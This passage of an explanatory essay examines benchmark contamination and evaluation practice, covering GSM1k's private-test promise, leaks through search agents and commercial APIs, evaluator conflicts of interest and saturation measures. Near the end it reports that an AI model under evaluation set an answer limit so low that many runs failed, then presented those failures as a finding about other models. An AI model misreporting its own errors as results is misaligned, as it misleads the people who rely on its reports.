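In March 2026 the LessWrong post repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with added clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. On these, the models' accuracy fell about as far as in the original study.

The team then had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether each clause was actually irrelevant. It passed only 117 of the 945, or 12%. One clause that passed said that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't affect any of the counts. One that failed gave last month's price next to the current one, so a careful reader might wonder which to use. On the 117 problems whose clauses passed, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

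GPT-4o is the most useful of the three because the team used the version that was current when Apple published. Progress since 2024 therefore cannot explain why it handled the clean problems. The more likely reason is that many of the added clauses were ambiguous and the models used information that a person might also have taken for a hint.

The re-run also has weaknesses. It did not use Apple's clauses, which may have been cleaner. A language model chose which problems to keep, and it may have kept the ones that language models find easy. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 36% of the clauses and agreed only modestly with the first, but the drops also disappeared with its selection. With 117 problems, the re-run could easily miss a true drop of three or four points, but not one of 30.

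The re-run also has little bearing on the smaller models. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a critique of the Apple study, points out that all but one of the open models in that study had 9 billion parameters or fewer. The re-run included none of them. For GPT-4o and the later Claude models, however, the irrelevant-clause result no longer gives much reason to doubt Zhang's verdict.

### Thinking time and new proofs

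Models that write out long chains of reasoning complicate the measurement in another way. Zhang and Celia Chen used public access to o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first such models, to reconstruct how its accuracy changes with the length of its reasoning. Because the score depends on that length, comparing an old test with a new one is fair only if the model has enough room to reason on both. If the new problems need slightly longer reasoning, a tight limit will lower the model's score on them relative to the old ones, even if it has not overfitted.

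Since 2024, a different kind of evidence has settled whether the best models can solve new problems. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI published it on 26 October with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The models cannot have recalled a published answer, because there was none. They may well have combined known methods, as mathematicians do, but proving the conjecture goes far beyond solving new problems of a familiar kind. The proof does not show whether a particular benchmark score is accurate, because a model that can prove a new theorem may still have trained on a test's questions and scored a few points too high. It is also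 no evidence of what the same developer's smaller models can do, since they may be much weaker.

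## The case for private test sets

In his May 2024 thread, Zhang called a private test set the ideal remedy for contamination. As the paper explains more fully, developers collect much of the public internet to train language models, so published test questions tend to end up in the training data. Unpublished questions cannot get there that way. But outsiders cannot check a test they cannot see, so Zhang and colleagues promised to publish theirs later.

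Publishing a test can do harm because developers cannot reliably filter its questions out of their training data. Many remove text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this method misses translations and paraphrases. Some also remove text that is close to the benchmark in meaning, but outsiders cannot check how carefully a company has filtered.

Filtering the training data also doesn't prevent a newer kind of leak, in which an AI agent with web access looks up the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on three public benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. When the team blocked the site, accuracy on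 those questions fell by about 15%.

If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about 0.45 points (3% of 15) to the overall score. Han and colleagues note that a single point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, and that Hugging Face may not be the only source of answers. An agent can also find answers posted online long after its training ended, so test makers can no longer protect a test just by publishing new questions.

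### The promise to publish GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k once three open-source models, each built on a different base model, had reached 95% on it, or in June 2025, whichever came first. The first version of the paper had given the end of 2025 as the fixed date. They expected that by the time of release, grade school arithmetic would be too easy to tell new models apart, so publishing the problems would do little harm. They advised the makers of other benchmarks to keep their questions private too, but to commit in advance to a date or condition for releasing them.

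They also held back a small reserve of problems that passed every quality check but were not in the final set. If GSM1k leaked, a model trained on it should do better on GSM1k than on the reserve. This comparison could detect only a large leak. The audit passed 1,375 problems and the final set has 1,205, so the reserve has at most 170. For a model that solves 90% of both sets, luck alone could easily produce a difference of almost 5 percentage points. The team dropped the reserve problems so that the sizes of the answers in the final set would match those in GSM8k. The reserve problems therefore probably have larger answers and are slightly harder for models, which would look like a leak even if there had been none.

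Scale AI soon put GSM1k to commercial use. On 29 May 2024, it announced a set of rankings from its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, with GSM1k as the mathematics test (*Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*). The company said its datasets would "remain private and unpublished", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's promise. It released only 50 sample problems at first.

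Scale AI retired the mathematics leaderboard in January 2025. By then, five models had scores between 95.1% and 96.6%, too close for a test of 1,205 problems to rank them reliably. Only one of the five, Llama 3.1 405B, was open, so these scores did not yet require the team to publish the problems.

The problems are now on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. Jeff Da, the paper's second author, uploaded the data around March 2025, about three months before the deadline. Uploads can be hidden at first, so the public release may have come later. Hugging Face lists the size only as between 1,000 and 10,000 rows, which is consistent with the full 1,205 problems and rules out a small sample. Each row has a question and a final answer, but not the annotators' worked solution. The licence field is blank, although the paper had promised the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

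The team therefore appears to have kept the main part of its promise, and probably early. It is unclear whether it also published the reserve. Developers can now train on GSM1k as easily as on GSM8k, so for a model trained since the release, a gap near zero may only mean that it was trained on both sets.

### Leaks through commercial models

Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so Zhang and colleagues had to send even their unpublished questions to the companies whose models they were evaluating. They believed that companies typically do not train on such queries, but they could not verify this. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test. A company can store every question, unlike a student, who remembers only a little of the exam. The queries do not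 include the answers, but a developer with a strong model could easily produce them for grade school arithmetic.

This objection has little force against the original study. The team ran the open models itself, and those had the largest gaps. Most of the commercial models already existed when their developers first received the questions, so the questions could not have been in their training data. The risk is that later models from the same companies could be trained on them.

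To address that danger, Scale by default allowed a model onto its leaderboards only if the developer had never had a model tested on the same questions before. Scale could make exceptions for major launches, but would grey out the entry and note the risk. Applied strictly, the rule would let Scale test each company's models only once on a given set of questions. Yet the final mathematics ranking includes versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro from April, May and August 2024, with scores of 90.5%, 92.3% and 94.7%. Google probably improved the model, but the scores alone don't rule out that the later versions had trained on the questions.

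Hiding the questions also does not stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta did this with 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed set of questions to leak because users write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. To prevent this, an evaluator has to limit how many scores it gives each developer. It also has to replace its questions regularly if it wants to keep testing the same companies.

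### Trusting the evaluator

When the questions are hidden, outsiders cannot find the mistakes in them, and there can be many. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the questions, official answers and model responses in six physics benchmarks. Most of the supposedly wrong responses they examined were due to a bad question, a wrong official answer or a grading error. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Some of that rise may come from dropping flawed questions, but an error of this size would be large enough to obscure most of the gaps that Zhang's team measured.

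Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) private while publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They support this compromise with case studies rather than an experiment. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, guarding the live questions but publishing test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. GSM1k came fairly close to this model even before its release, because the paper described how the team had written and checked the problems. Even with a published design, finding errors in the answer key takes independent experts who can see the questions.

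An evaluator may also have a financial interest in the results. Scale sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) names OpenAI and Cohere as customers. An evaluator in this position could favour its clients by choosing questions that suit their models. It could also favour them unintentionally if the same people write training data and judge the models' answers, because they may prefer answers in their own style.

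To measure this second effect, Bansal and Maini simulated two data companies, using GPT-4o as the annotators for one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other. GPT-4o and Claude each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both judges then compared the two copies' responses to 805 new queries. The table shows how often each judge preferred each copy.

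| Judge | Copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. On the Elo scale, which Chatbot Arena has used for its rankings, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers scored 1003 when GPT-4o judged it and 959 when Claude did.

Both percentages come from the same difference of 93 votes (407 − 314 and 489 − 396), divided by different totals, so they are less informative than they look. The judges disagreed in the direction one would expect from bias, but the experiment doesn't show which of them was biased. GPT-4o may have failed to see that Claude's copy was better, or the copies may have been equally good and only Claude favoured its own.

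Either way, the result matters more for leaderboards on which people judge long answers than for GSM1k, where each answer is a whole number and taste plays little part. Bansal and Maini also say they do not see the effect in Scale's actual rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers. The case for disclosure grew stronger in June 2025, when Meta, whose Llama models Scale had ranked, bought 49% of Scale. The GSM1k study and its leaderboard had ended by then, so the purchase casts no doubt on the published gaps.

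### How long a private test stays useful

Keeping a test private may not make it last. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and asked which had become saturated, meaning that they could no longer reliably separate the best models. For each one, they compared the scores of the first and fifth models, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>5</sub>, with the uncertainty in the difference:

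SE = √[(s<sub>1</sub>(1 − s<sub>1</sub>) + s<sub>5</sub>(1 − s<sub>5</sub>)) / √n]

R = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the top five are nearly level and close to 0 when they are far apart. The team counted values of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private benchmarks, and the team advised developers of new tests not to rely on secrecy alone.

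On the final GSM1k leaderboard, for example, the top score was 96.6% and the fifth was 95.1%, which gives an SE of 0.048, an R of 0.31 and an index of 0.91. By this measure, GSM1k was very highly saturated within eight months of the leaderboard's launch, although its full question set was still private.

The exact figure depends heavily on the square root of n in the first formula, which treats GSM1k's 1,205 problems as if there were only 35. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With n itself, R would be 1.85 and the index only 0.03, although the first model's lead over the fifth would still fall just short of 1.96, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. When the team used n for all its benchmarks, their order changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The count of 29 is therefore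 much less reliable than the broad comparison between benchmarks.

The comparison of public and private tests has a more basic weakness, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if only a quarter of all private tests were saturated, a random sample of four would include two or more saturated tests about 26% of the time. The study provides no good evidence that secrecy extends a test's life, but its private sample is too small to show that private tests saturate as fast as public ones.

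Saturation also doesn't show that a test has leaked. If every leading model learns arithmetic, all of them will score near 100% on an arithmetic test, even a perfectly secret one. The test no longer helps anyone choose between them, but its scores are accurate. A leaked test can still produce widely spread scores, some of them too high. Zhang's argument is about accuracy, so the study has little bearing on it. The study is evidence against expecting a private test to remain useful for years, and harder questions may not extend its useful life much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

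### Other remedies

Alternatively, evaluators can generate new questions for every test. Zhang and colleagues discuss programs that vary a problem's numbers, much as Apple's templates did, and never use the same version twice. This prevents a model from reciting an old answer, and the evaluator does not have to store a secret set. But a developer can still train on the template. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between 14 benchmarks built on templates and 46 others.

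Humanity's Last Exam, which Zhang co-authored with many others, has 2,500 public questions and a further private set for checking overfitting. This allowed a public-private comparison from the start, which GSM8k lacked until GSM1k was created. If the exam's two sets come from the same pool of submissions, they should also match more closely than a test and a later imitation. Publication has let physicists correct the public questions, but it has also let search agents copy the answers.

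Quanta Magazine interviewed the computer scientist Moritz Hardt about his new book on benchmarks in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Hardt doubts that absolute scores were ever the purpose of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that a model's accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while the ranking of models mostly stays the same. The ImageNet remake fits this pattern. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking.

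Hardt thinks language models threaten that stability because each has had a different and unknown amount of practice for the test. His remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This addresses practice that raises a model's scores on old and new questions alike, which GSM1k cannot detect. But the extra training does not make a model forget test answers it has memorised, so unseen questions would still be useful. Outsiders also can't train a commercial model unless its owner lets them. And the results show how well a model could do after training, which may not help someone who wants to use it as sold.

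Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead gives models its own everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. Staff grade the results against the standard they expect of employees, where 100% means Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An ordinary benchmark with one correct answer per question would be unlikely to reveal that kind of mistake.

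Newer models followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. The tasks come from a single organisation, so models might do better or worse elsewhere. Hong and colleagues had suggested that benchmark scores can mislead because developers train for them and because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Private questions would not solve the second problem.
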